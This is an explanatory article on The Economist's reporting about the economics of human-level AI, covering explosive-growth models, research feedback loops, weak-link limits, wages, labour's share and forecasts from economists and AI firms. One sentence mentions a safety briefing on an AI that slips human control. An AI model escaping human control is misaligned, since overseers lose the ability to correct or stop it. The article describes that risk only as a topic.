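# The Economist on the economics of AGI and explosive growth

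## What has The Economist published on the economics of human-level AI?

The Economist, a British weekly covering politics, business and economics, has published articles since May 2023 on what would happen to an economy if machines became as good as people at most kinds of work. They cover the speed of growth, wages, interest rates and the taxes that governments would need. The writers mostly explain academic economists' models to a general reader and compare them with the forecasts of people who run AI companies.

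*What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?* (2025), the most detailed of the articles, reports two very different forecasts. People in Silicon Valley expect AI to soon lift economic growth to 20-30% a year or more, while Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates that it will add no more than 1-2% to world output in total over a decade. Neither is The Economist's own forecast, and how far a statement in its pages represents the publication's view depends on the kind of article.

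### Who writes the articles

The Economist prints its staff's work without bylines. The writer of the 2023 essay that began the run is identified only as "your correspondent". Guest essays, which appear under the heading By Invitation, are signed. A leader is an editorial that gives the publication's opinion. A briefing is a long report that explains a subject and quotes people who disagree about it. Free exchange is a regular column on economic ideas and research, usually built around a few academic papers. So the case for inheritance taxes in a leader is The Economist's own, whereas the 20-30% figure in the growth briefing comes from the technologists whose hopes the briefing examines.

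Writers' names are sometimes published elsewhere. The Society of Professional Economists, a British association, posted the growth briefing for its members in November 2025 and listed Henry Curr of The Economist as its author. Articles go online a day or two before the printed issue, so the two dates can differ. Curr's briefing appeared online on July 24th 2025 and in the issue of July 26th.

### The terms and the arithmetic

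Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled meaning, and The Economist has used at least three. *What would humans do in a world of super-AI?* (2023) describes a general AI as one better than the very best of humanity at everything. The July 2025 leader, which Irving Wladawsky-Berger quotes on his technology blog, uses a less demanding definition, an AI better than the average human at all cognitive tasks. Curr's, the least demanding, is an AI that can outperform most people at most desk jobs. Such an AI might be able to replace an accountant but not a plumber, while one that meets the 2023 definition would be better than humans at every job. Curr's definition is the most useful for economics because it separates desk work from physical work, and much of the disagreement over wages depends on whether robots keep pace with software. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable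 than any human.

Explosive growth means growth in world output of roughly 20-30% a year or more. Because growth compounds, such rates are easier to picture as doubling times. Output that grows at a rate *g* each year doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The historical rates below are those Curr gives.

| Growth a year | Where the rate comes from | Years for output to double |
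|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Average of the 17 centuries before 1700 | 693 |
| 0.5% | 1700 to 1820 | 139 |
| 1.9% | End of the 19th century | 37 |
| 2.8% | Average of the 20th century | 25 |
| 20% | Lower end of the Silicon Valley range | 3.8 |
| 30% | Upper end of that range | 2.6 |

(Curr puts the first doubling time at nearly a millennium, which fits a growth rate of about 0.07%, rounded up to 0.1%.) Over 25 years, an economy growing at 2.8% doubles in size. At 20% it becomes 95 times as large, and at 30% about 700 times. Growth has sped up before, as the table shows, and people who expect an AI explosion rely on that history. But the earlier accelerations took centuries, and the step from 2.8% to 20% is larger, in percentage points, than all of them combined.

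Labour's share is the part of national income that goes to workers. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings, land, patents and company shares. In the 1960s Nicholas Kaldor, an economist at Cambridge University, observed that labour's share had stayed at about twice capital's. *How to share the AI windfall* (2026), a Free exchange column, says this has mostly held true, though on some measures America's labour share has since fallen. Workers' pay can rise even as their share falls. If an economy's output grows from $100 to $1,000 and workers' income grows from $67 to $300, their share drops from 67% to 30% but their income more than quadruples.

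Whether labour's share falls depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input to production can replace another. For machines and workers, it is the percentage change in the number of machines firms use per worker, divided by the percentage change in wages relative to the cost of a machine. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2, and spending on machines rises relative to wages. If firms use only 0.5% more, the elasticity is 0.5, and spending on machines falls relative to wages because the lower price outweighs the extra quantity. At an elasticity of 1, the two effects cancel and labour's share does not change. The elasticity is zero if every truck needs one driver, however cheap trucks become, and it would approach infinity if trucks could drive themselves as well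 as any human.

### From thought experiments to a growth forecast

*What would humans do in a world of super-AI?* came out in late May 2023, half a year after the launch of ChatGPT. It assumes that AI is benevolent and controllable, that people can tell it apart from humans, and that energy limits no longer hold back its use, then asks what would be left for people to do. Its answers are play, politics and work that earns a "human premium", the extra that buyers pay because a person did the work. Artificial diamonds give a sense of how large this premium could be. They have the same molecular structure as mined ones, yet by one estimate they sell at a discount of around 70%. The comparison is imperfect, since diamond buyers are paying for the stone's origin in the ground rather than for human work, but it does show that people will pay heavily for a history that leaves no physical trace.

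The essay also raises the possibility that measured growth could fall to zero even with extremely powerful AI, if people insist on goods and services from other humans and machines cannot speed those up. Slow growth would then be a sign that material wants had largely been met, and GDP would be a poor guide to how much had changed because of AI.

In 2024 The Economist returned to the theme in a piece about "Deep Utopia", a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Nightly, an Australian news site, reprinted it as *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left for humans?* Bostrom imagines first a "post-scarcity" world, where AI does all economically valuable work at almost no cost, and then a "post-instrumental" one, where AI is also better than people at tasks such as raising children. The Economist mainly objects to the label "post-scarcity", because land would stay scarce,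 as would positional goods, which people value because others lack them, such as tickets to the hottest event. The economist Fred Hirsch argued in the 1970s that such goods make up a larger share of what people want as they grow richer. An economy with limitless manufactured goods could therefore still have expensive housing and fierce competition for status.

The July 2025 cover package examined what AGI would do to growth and markets. The Economist's newsletter describes two long briefings. One covers safety, including terrorists who use AI to build biological weapons, an AI that slips human control, and a race in which no company feels able to slow down. The other, by Curr, covers the conditions for explosive growth and its effects on workers and investors. The accompanying leader, "The economics of superintelligence", argued that the technology bosses' claim needs thinking through even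 if one doesn't believe they are probably right, because if it came true the consequences would match anything in the history of the world economy.

That argument rests on the size of the stakes, which isn't enough by itself, because anyone can invent an unlikely event with vast consequences and nobody can study them all. AGI has a better claim on economists' time because AI has progressed faster than forecasters expected. In the summer of 2022, forecasters on Metaculus, an online prediction platform, expected an AI that could pass for human in a two-hour chat, assemble a model car and pass other tests by the early 2040s. A year later they expected it by the early 2030s. Curr makes the broader point that for most of a decade AI has passed its benchmarks sooner than people forecast. This is good evidence about what AI can do, but much weaker evidence about economic output, which depends on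 what firms and governments do with it.

### The articles of 2026

The Economist took up that gap in late February 2026, in a report that The Nightly reprinted as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The newspaper asked whether AI explains why America's economy grew by 2.2% in 2025 while employers hardly hired. Its main calculation starts with generative AI's share of American working hours, which rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% by mid-2025, an increase of 1.6 percentage points. In real workplaces the technology raises productivity by 15-30% on average, according to a review by Maria del Rio-Chanona of University College London and colleagues. Multiplying the increase in hours by that productivity gain gives a boost of roughly 0.25-0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over the year.

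The Economist thinks even this is too generous, because it assumes that workers put all the saved time to good use. But the figures for hours were more than six months old when the report appeared, a long time in this field, and the method leaves out gains from reorganising whole firms around the technology, which is how electric motors and computers eventually raised productivity. By May 11th The Economist's tone on productivity had changed completely. *America is experiencing a productivity miracle* (2026) announced a revival, though according to its subtitle little of it was due to AI so far.

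Three days later The Economist published several articles on work. The cover leader, *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), printed in the May 16th issue as "How to prepare for a jobs apocalypse", argues that governments should start on a safety-net now, before mass job losses show up in the data. Its companion, *The jobs apocalypse* (2026), opens with a survey in which Americans on average saw a 22% chance of losing their job within five years, more than they did during the financial crisis of 2007-09. It also looks at the history, in which technology has never caused unemployment on the scale now feared. *How to share the AI windfall*, the Free exchange column of the same date, considers how states would fund themselves if income moved from workers to owners of capital. On June 11th *How to share AI riches* (2026) turned to the politics and asked whether redistribution makes sense,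 as the idea gains ground with people as different as Donald Trump and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

The Economist's *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* (June 15th 2026) is about the people who do this research. ("AI-pilled" is online slang for being convinced that AI will change nearly everything.) It reports that most academic economists seem oddly uninterested in a technology that might transform the world, and that the centre of research on the economics of AI is moving away from universities.

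Some later appointments fit the claim. Charles (Chad) Jones of Stanford University co-wrote the 2019 study of AI and growth on which the 2023 essay relies. He went on leave from June 30th to work as a paid employee of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), the Chinese version of his article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, October 2026) lists Alex Imas as Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

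Two careers are too few to establish a trend, and the theory still comes mostly from universities. Professors worked on nearly every model in Curr's briefing, and Jones finished his article before Anthropic approached him. The claim looks strongest when applied to who now has the money and motive to work on these questions full time. If it is right, readers will need to check economists' employers more often, since an economist at an AI company has a better view of the technology but also a stake in how important it seems.

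Over the summer The Economist wrote more about how badly prepared governments were. The issue of August 8th 2026 included "Governments are making a dangerous bet on the AI boom" and "Can America retrain workers before AI leaves them behind?" A cover leader of July 23rd, *Should you be afraid of Elon Musk?* (2026), had already complained that thinking about how to prepare society lagged far behind the race to build the machines. Musk had told The Economist that he expected a world of infinite abundance in which money no longer matters. The leader agrees that an infinite supply of everything would make everything free, but argues that supply cannot be infinite because energy, raw materials and Manhattan penthouses are all finite. It also asks who would finance the robots in the meantime if savers believed that their money was about to become worthless. Long-term investors in SpaceX, Musk's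 rocket and AI company, have to believe both in his vision of AI and that saving still serves some purpose.

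## Under what conditions would AI make economic growth explode?

According to *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?*, machines would have to replace workers in production and then researchers as well. Economists mostly agree that growth would be very fast if machines could do everything. They disagree about growth in an economy where machines can do most things but not all, a stage that would come first and might last a long time.

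### Machines that build machines

In an ordinary economy, investment can't sustain growth by itself because machines need workers. If a factory doubles its lathes but not its workforce, some lathes stand idle. On the usual assumption that capital earns a third of income, doubling the capital stock with an unchanged workforce raises output by only 26% (two to the power of one-third). Each new machine adds less output than the last, but machines wear out just as fast, so growth from investment eventually stops.

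Machines that can do workers' jobs remove this limit. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the review of models on which the briefing relies, start with the simplest case, in which machines are perfect substitutes for people. Once machines vastly outnumber workers, output depends only on how many machines there are and how much each produces. Then:

growth rate = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation rate

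Suppose people save 30% of output, each $1 of capital produces $0.50 of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out annually. Growth is then 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.10, or a constant 10% a year. That is more than three times the 20th-century average but not an explosion. Curr concludes in the briefing that even total automation of production would not cause explosive growth if technology did not improve.

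Technology usually improves, though, and Trammell and Korinek show that ordinary progress would be enough to make growth accelerate. If machines in the example become 2% more productive each year, after 35 years $1 of capital produces $1 of output, and the capital stock grows by 0.3 × 1 − 0.05 = 25% a year. Human researchers working at their usual pace could therefore bring about explosive growth in a generation. Automated research would make it happen sooner.

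Scarce natural resources, which now earn less than 5% of income, would slow this process. If their share stayed at 5% while machines took over all the work, growth would settle at the rate of technical progress divided by 0.05. Progress of 1% a year would yield annual growth of 20%, compared with 1.5% in an economy where capital earns a third of income. If resources proved harder to replace, their share would rise and they would eventually hold growth down.

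### Research that speeds itself up

The second condition creates a loop in which better technology raises output, the extra output pays for more machines, and the machines do more research. But ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Let *A* be the level of technology, and suppose its growth rate is proportional to *A* raised to the power θ (theta), the net strength of the loop. As technology improves, its growth rate falls if θ is negative, stays constant if θ is zero, and rises if θ is positive.

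If θ = 1 and technology starts out growing at 5% a year, it doubles in 10 years. By then it is growing at 10% a year, so the next doubling takes 5 years and the one after that 2.5. The sum 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … never exceeds 20, so technology doubles infinitely many times within 20 years. Economists call this a finite-time singularity. It arrives after 1 ÷ (θ × the starting growth rate) years, so a weak loop can take very long to matter. With θ = 0.1 and the same starting growth rate, the singularity is 200 years away.

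Curr treats the singularity as an argument against the model. Output cannot be infinite, so some assumption must fail first. He is right, but the argument doesn't show when that would happen. In the example, technology is already 16 times better 15 months before the singularity. Physical limits are also a long way off. Trammell and Korinek point out that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. If energy use grew at 20% a year, it would take about 47 years to close that gap.

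Whether the loop is strong enough depends on the returns to research, the percentage by which technology eventually improves if research effort permanently rises by 1%. If machines did all the research but production still needed people, this number would have to exceed one for growth to explode. Trammell and Korinek report that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put it at about one-third for the economy as a whole. Automating production lowers that threshold, so that with returns of one-third, growth explodes if capital's share of income in production exceeds two-thirds, about double its usual level.

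The returns look much higher in the industries that make AI, at around 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for software. In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Korinek model an economy in which better chips and better software both increase the number of virtual researchers. Progress in these two industries could therefore set off an explosion even if average returns across the economy are too low to do so. But the estimates for those industries may be too high, because they ignore help from discoveries made elsewhere. Research may also need real-world data and experiments, which more virtual scientists could not speed up.

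Even a loop too weak for a singularity could produce a burst of progress. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The chips' total computing power has been doubling about every ten months.

### Weak links and the Baumol effect

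Aghion, Jones and Jones make the main objection to all this in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, first circulated in 2017. They argue that whatever is essential but hard to improve may limit growth, however good the economy gets at everything else. The Economist used the same reasoning in its 2023 essay to suggest that measured growth could fall to zero.

They build on the work of William Baumol, an American economist. A violinist takes as long to play a sonata today as in 1800, yet earns far more, because orchestras must compete for workers with employers whose productivity has soared. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. The Baumol effect is the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to become more expensive and take a larger share of spending.

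Curr illustrates the other side of the effect with food. In 1909 Americans each bought 3,400 calories a day for 43% of their incomes. Now they buy 3,900 for 11%. Farming improved enormously but people ate only 15% more, so its share of spending fell. Benjamin Jones, one of the three authors, makes the same point in a passage quoted in *On not feeling the AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, but agriculture has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of percent.

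The constraint can be tight even in a simple model where production consists of many equally important tasks, each with one worker, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. At that elasticity, output equals 1 divided by the average of (1 ÷ the amount of each task). If AI does a share *s* of the tasks in unlimited amounts for free, those tasks contribute zero to the average and the others contribute 1 − *s*. Output then rises from 1 to 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) if the displaced workers stay idle. If they all move to the remaining tasks, more of each gets done, and the ceiling rises to 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)².

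| Share of tasks AI does for free | Maximum output if displaced workers stay idle | Maximum output if they move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Sceptics can point to the first row, where free and unlimited AI for a third of all work would raise output by only half if nobody changed jobs. Optimists can point to the last row, because the ceiling on output rises steeply as the last few tasks are automated. They disagree largely about how long those tasks would still need people.

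Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, who is generally bullish about AI, expects them to last for some time. He told Curr that as AI gets stronger, weaknesses elsewhere matter more, and he listed energy, regulation, data, sluggish institutions and human stupidity. Aghion and his co-authors add that even if AI improves the search for ideas, there may be few good ones left to find.

Dominic Coey of Meta answers the sceptics in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. He discusses a recent paper in which Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use past automation to show how weak links restrain a growth explosion. Coey finds it a sensible account of the past but doubts that it will persuade optimists, because nothing in the model is specific to AI. His doubt seems fair, since past machines left many tasks that only people could do, and the two sides disagree about whether AI will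 too.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI, a research group, has tried to quantify the whole process in *GATE* (2025), which models it as a loop. Investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and software. These determine "effective compute", the amount of calculation available after allowing for more efficient algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks and supplies more "digital workers" for those it can already do. Output rises, and part of the increase is reinvested in chips and research.

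Some of the model's assumptions are unrealistically optimistic. A single benevolent planner, who in the default version knows exactly how AI will develop, decides how the world invests. With enough compute, AI automates every task, and the model does not distinguish between desk work and manual work. Displaced workers move instantly to whatever tasks remain. One assumption is cautious, since AI speeds up research only on chips and AI software.

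One of the two figures the briefing took from this model is that growth passes 20% a year once AI can automate about a third of tasks. The figure comes from *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), which says that growth may exceed 20% when AI can automate 30% of tasks, and that growth above 30% requires AI that can automate 50-70%.

This is compatible with the table above, where automating a third of tasks adds at most half to output if workers stay in their jobs. That ceiling applies to the level of output, while growth depends on how quickly the economy reaches it. A 50% gain is about 22% a year if spread over two years, but only 2% a year over 20. GATE's ceiling is also higher, because its default elasticity is about 0.6 and its workers change jobs freely. With those settings, automating a third of tasks at no cost could raise the effective supply of labour up to 2.8 times,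 or about 23% a year over five years. The 20% figure is therefore mostly a claim about speed. By default the model has the world economy growing at 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely.

The other estimate is that the world should have invested $25trn in AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output and 50 times the $500bn planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The reasoning is that workers worldwide earn around $50trn a year, so if AI could eventually do all their work, getting there slightly sooner would justify an enormous investment.

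Anson Ho told Curr that the model is "definitely wrong" but that it is hard to tell why. Economists think it exaggerates the incentive to invest in research, whose benefits mostly go to others. AI companies think it underestimates what happens once AI improves itself. Epoch AI tested the economists' objection by making research spending less effective, and the 2025 investment figure barely changed. Adding doubt about whether AI could ever automate more than 30% of tasks lowered that figure from 24% of world output to about 15%. With both changes, and with displaced workers unable to switch tasks, growth still reached 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

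Potlogea and Ho conclude that rapid growth is more plausible than most economists think. Their results show that rapid growth doesn't depend on one generous setting. But the $25trn counts against the model. Either investors in 2025 were missing the best opportunity in history by a very wide margin, or they saw obstacles that the model leaves out. Potlogea and Ho concede that the second is possible, and an obvious obstacle would be that robots don't yet work well.

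### What economists expect

Daron Acemoglu, at the other end of the range, estimates that AI will add no more than 1-2% to world output over a decade. He multiplies the share of tasks AI affects by the average cost saving on them. If AI affects 5% of tasks, roughly his assumption, and cuts their costs by an average of 15%, productivity rises by 0.75%, and extra investment adds somewhat more to output. The result depends heavily on the 5% figure, which, as Curr notes, rests partly on research from 2023. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with other inputs and reached a very different answer, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

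The 5% now looks too low. By mid-2025 Americans were using generative AI for a larger share of their working hours than that, and the tools have improved much since. Acemoglu himself takes larger effects seriously. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he joined more than 200 economists, executives and researchers in an open letter urging research and guardrails before AI brings a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution".

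Charles Jones, now at Anthropic, leaves the outcome open in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. He expects AI to at least contribute to growth as earlier technologies such as electricity and semiconductors did. He also thinks there is a good case that automating intelligence itself is different.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that standard theory allows an explosion but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10-15 years. They offer 4-5% as a more reasonable baseline, and even 4.7% would double incomes in 15 years. In their view double-digit growth requires five things at once:

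- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Firms invest in the extra output and find buyers for it.
- No AI-driven cyber-attacks destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and so makes technology advance explosively.

The last is too strict in theory, since the economy in the first worked example grew at 10% with no technical progress. The second is much harder to get around, because it is the Baumol effect again. Ben Moll and Alex Imas have also bet that America's real GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They could win even if growth reached several times their baseline.

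Other forecasters are even more cautious. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study involving the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed economists, AI-company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was for the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Asked to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many mental and physical tasks, experts raised their forecast only to about 4%. The experts disagreed less about how fast AI would improve than about what very capable AI would do to the economy, so better forecasts of AI progress alone would not settle the argument.

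*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, presents scenarios rather than a forecast and attaches no probabilities to them. The task shares below come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| Scenario for America in 2030 | Share of all tasks AI does | GDP compared with no AI | Annual growth |
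|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | +32% | 15.4% |

These figures fit the weak-link arithmetic. The model uses an elasticity of 0.5. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly a third of tasks and adds 32% to output, which is within the 50% ceiling. Growth reaches 15% because most of the gain arrives after 2027. Growth could not stay that high for long unless AI kept taking over new tasks, and the model includes no advances in robotics.

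The model also leaves out some of the feedback from research to automation, so it cannot produce a singularity. Korinek and colleagues say their small estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably a lower bound. Several outside reviewers told Anthropic much the same for *What will our economic future look like?*

### The evidence so far

Growth had not exploded by late 2026. The Economist found in February and May that AI had boosted American productivity modestly at most. *AI: Exponential hype meets a linear reality?* (Anders Lisdorf, 2026) cites an Economist analysis that found productivity growth broadly in line with its average since 1950.

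Official statistics may mismeasure AI's contribution to growth. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because it counts the huge spending on equipment, and also understate the wider benefits. Firms often record the cost of training a model as a running expense, though it is an investment. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page in August 2026 estimates that official figures understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that Nvidia, the chip designer, generates in the country. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028, which would be a serious error, but correcting today's gap would raise growth in 2025 only from 2.2% to about 2.5%.

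Ordinary growth today is weak evidence against an explosion led by research, because such an explosion would give little warning in GDP. Progress inside the AI laboratories should show up earlier. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

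Doubling in seven months is fast, but the 46% success rate covers only tasks that staff chose to hand over, and AI's share of all research may be much smaller. Even if AI did 46% of research at no cost, the gain under the formula above would be at most about 1.9 times, or 3.4 times if the researchers moved to the remaining work. A single increase of that size would raise the level of technology without permanently raising its growth rate. Growth would explode only if the agents kept taking over the harder parts of research, such as writing the code that serves models to users, where they succeeded 25% of the time.

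## What would happen to wages and labour's share if machines could replace workers?

Labour's share would probably fall a long way, but wages could collapse, stagnate or soar. In *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?*, Curr describes a world in which workers are redundant and another in which some earn fortunes, depending on how well machines are assumed to replace people.

### A cap on wages, or an explosion

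If an AI can do everything a worker can, equally well, the cost of running it caps the worker's wage, because no employer will pay a person more than the AI costs. If a year of an AI worker's time costs $50,000 and the cost halves annually, the cap is $25,000 after one year and about $1,560 after five. Curr concludes that if AI becomes cheap and capable enough, only people who own capital will have an income. He cites the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus, who showed that all income eventually goes to the owners of capital if machines are good enough substitutes for workers and keep accumulating.

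Nordhaus also studied machines that replace workers less than perfectly, and in that case he found that wages explode. A simple economy shows why:

output = (0.5 × √K + 0.5 × √L)²

Here *K* is the number of machines, *L* is the number of workers, and the elasticity of substitution is 2. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker would add. With *L* fixed at 1, the wage is 0.25 × (√K + 1).

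| Machines | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 100 | 30.25 | 2.75 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 25.25 | 1% |

Workers end up 50 times richer but receive almost none of the national income, because output grows 2,550-fold. Curr sees a hint of this in tech firms, which pay their stars enormous salaries even though an unusually large share of the firms' income goes to owners.

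Labour's share can also be high when wages are low. If the elasticity in this economy were 0.5, adding 10,000 machines would raise labour's share from 50% to almost 100%, but the wage would stay below 2 however many more were added. Extra machines would be of little use without more workers, so workers would receive nearly all the income, but the economy would only have doubled in size.

The example treats all workers as identical. In practice, AI could cap an accountant's pay while raising a star engineer's, so the average wage could rise sharply with little benefit to people in ordinary desk jobs.

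### How low the cap could go

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, works out where wages would settle if computers could do every job, including physical jobs through robots. Restrepo assumes that each task takes a certain amount of computing. Workers are then worth the computing they save, and wages converge to the cost of the computing that would replace them. Unlike the cap in the $50,000 example, this cost eventually stops falling, because algorithms reach a limit of efficiency and computing always has other valuable uses. But adding computers raises output without making workers more valuable, so labour's share tends to zero.

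People might still do some jobs even then. Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality, which the economy can grow without. Machines take over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but only at wages below the cap, because otherwise firms would automate it too.

Labour's share could shrink quickly. On Trammell and Korinek's figures (10 million virtual researchers in early 2026, doubling every ten months), chips running software as good as a human brain would match a human workforce of 3.5 billion in about seven years. In Restrepo's model, labour's share would then be at most half, and roughly eight years later at most 0.1%. AI software is not yet as good as a human brain at every kind of work, so neither period has begun.

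Restrepo nevertheless finds that average wages would be at least as high as before AGI. He argues that a group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they produce today. A competitive market would pay them what they are worth to the wider economy, so they could not gain by moving. Some workers would still lose. Once AI can do a person's last remaining task, their pay can fall suddenly, because their old wage reflected a scarcity that has ended.

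The argument also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs, and Restrepo and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI differ over this assumption. An AI-free zone would need land and energy, and its inhabitants would have to bid for them against AI companies. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if land and energy are also scarce. He expects the damage to be limited because AI would help expand the supply of both, and he points out that the sum of wages and returns to land would still rise. That would help workers who own land but not those who rent.

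Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts land into the model:

output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

*A* is the level of technology, *L* now counts AI workers as well as people, *W* is a fixed amount of land, and the three exponents sum to 1. If AI workers and machines both double, the wage is multiplied by 2⁻ᶜ. With *c* at 0.05, roughly the share of income that natural resources earn today, each doubling cuts the wage by only 3.4%, and AI workers and machines must increase a million-fold to halve it. Better technology raises the wage. In the earlier example of an economy growing at 20% a year on technical progress of 1%, this gain would be exactly offset if AI workers multiplied as fast as output, leaving wages flat.

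Barnett expects wages to fall eventually because technology has physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding AI workers to the same land pushes wages down, much as population growth did before the Industrial Revolution. Curr cites the economic historian Greg Clark, who found that an English construction worker earned the same real wage in 1800 as in 1230. Hunger put a floor under wages in those centuries, because a starving population shrinks and labour becomes scarce again. AI workers need only energy and hardware, so competition from them could drive wages below the price of a person's food.

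Economists often reply that even if AI were better at every job, people would still have work in the jobs where they were least far behind, which is where their comparative advantage would lie. Barnett agrees that people could find work, but objects that comparative advantage does not determine how much that work would pay.

He guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within a century. His argument about physical limits supports the longer forecast much better, because he thinks technology is still far from those limits. A collapse within 20 years would more likely come from another mechanism he describes, in which AI workers multiply faster than the factories and railways they need to be productive. He stresses that he is forecasting wages rather than living standards, since people could live on dividends, state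 benefits or charity.

### Plumbers, nannies and selective abundance

The Economist has offered several reasons why paid work might survive. The simplest is that slow progress in robotics would leave plumbing, sports coaching and much else to people. Curr suggests that wages in these jobs could rise through something like the Baumol effect. Employers usually have to raise pay because workers could take other jobs, but AGI would eliminate many of those alternatives. Higher pay would instead depend on spending by AI's owners and elite workers, who might use their fortunes to eat at restaurants and hire nannies, as rich people do now.

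Curr doesn't estimate how large this spending would be. It would have to be very large, because former accountants and programmers would be looking for the same jobs and holding wages down. The protection would end once robots could do those jobs too.

While it lasted, people who were not rich would have what Curr calls selective abundance. Goods from AI-run factories and digital entertainment could be almost free, and food could become much cheaper. Child care and eating out would become more expensive, because their prices follow wages. Suppose an accountant on $80,000 retrains as a nanny on $60,000, while a year of child care rises from $20,000 to $30,000 and the price of manufactured goods falls by 90%. Her salary now buys seven and a half times as many manufactured goods as before, but two years of child care instead of four, so whether she is better off depends on whether she has small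 children.

### The human premium

In *What would humans do in a world of super-AI?* The Economist considered a harder case, in which robots are superhuman as well. People would then have jobs only where customers preferred a human. The best example is chess, which has grown in popularity since a computer beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning grandmaster, in 1997. The Economist also expects people to value carers and therapists who give up scarce time for them, and to trust other people with secrets they would keep from a machine. Its evidence on price is that artificial diamonds sell at a 70% discount, so buyers pay more than three times as much for mined ones.

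A large premium could hold measured growth near zero, as the essay claims, because statisticians calculate GDP growth by weighting each sector's growth by its share of spending. Suppose machine output grows by 20% a year and the output of human services doesn't grow. If people spend half their money on each, GDP rises by 10% a year. Once machine-made goods have become so cheap that they take only 1% of spending, GDP rises by 0.2% a year.

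The Economist's 2024 piece on "Deep Utopia" also points to the wish to outdo other people, a motive that would survive any amount of abundance. But competition for status creates work only if people are competing for other people's time. Money spent on tickets to the most popular concert goes to a singer, while money spent on a house at the best address goes mostly to whoever owned the land. Competition for status is therefore more likely to raise prices than wages.

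Philip Trammell, Korinek's co-author on the review of growth models, tests the human premium in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He begins by showing how little it takes for the argument to work. Imagine that machine-made goods can give a person up to 10 points of satisfaction and human-made ones only 1:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

*K* and *L* are now the amounts of machine-made and human-made goods that people consume. With *L* fixed at 1, people spend 9% of their money on human-made goods when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10. By then they have nearly all they want from machines, so even with a mild taste for human work they spend most of their budget on it.

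Trammell still thinks that labour's share will probably approach zero, for several reasons:

- Human work is not the only thing that will stay scarce. Natural beaches, historical artefacts and patented products will too. Mining alone is 1.2% of America's GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6%.
- People and governments may never have enough of some machine-made goods. An army's value depends on the size of the enemy's, so both sides can keep spending.
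- Enjoying human work takes time. Many people already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver, and the rich among them would not switch back even if the driver were free.
- Rich people can compete for status by owning rocket companies and sports teams instead of hiring large staffs.
- Inventors keep creating new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend everything else on songs. They bought cars and smartphones instead.

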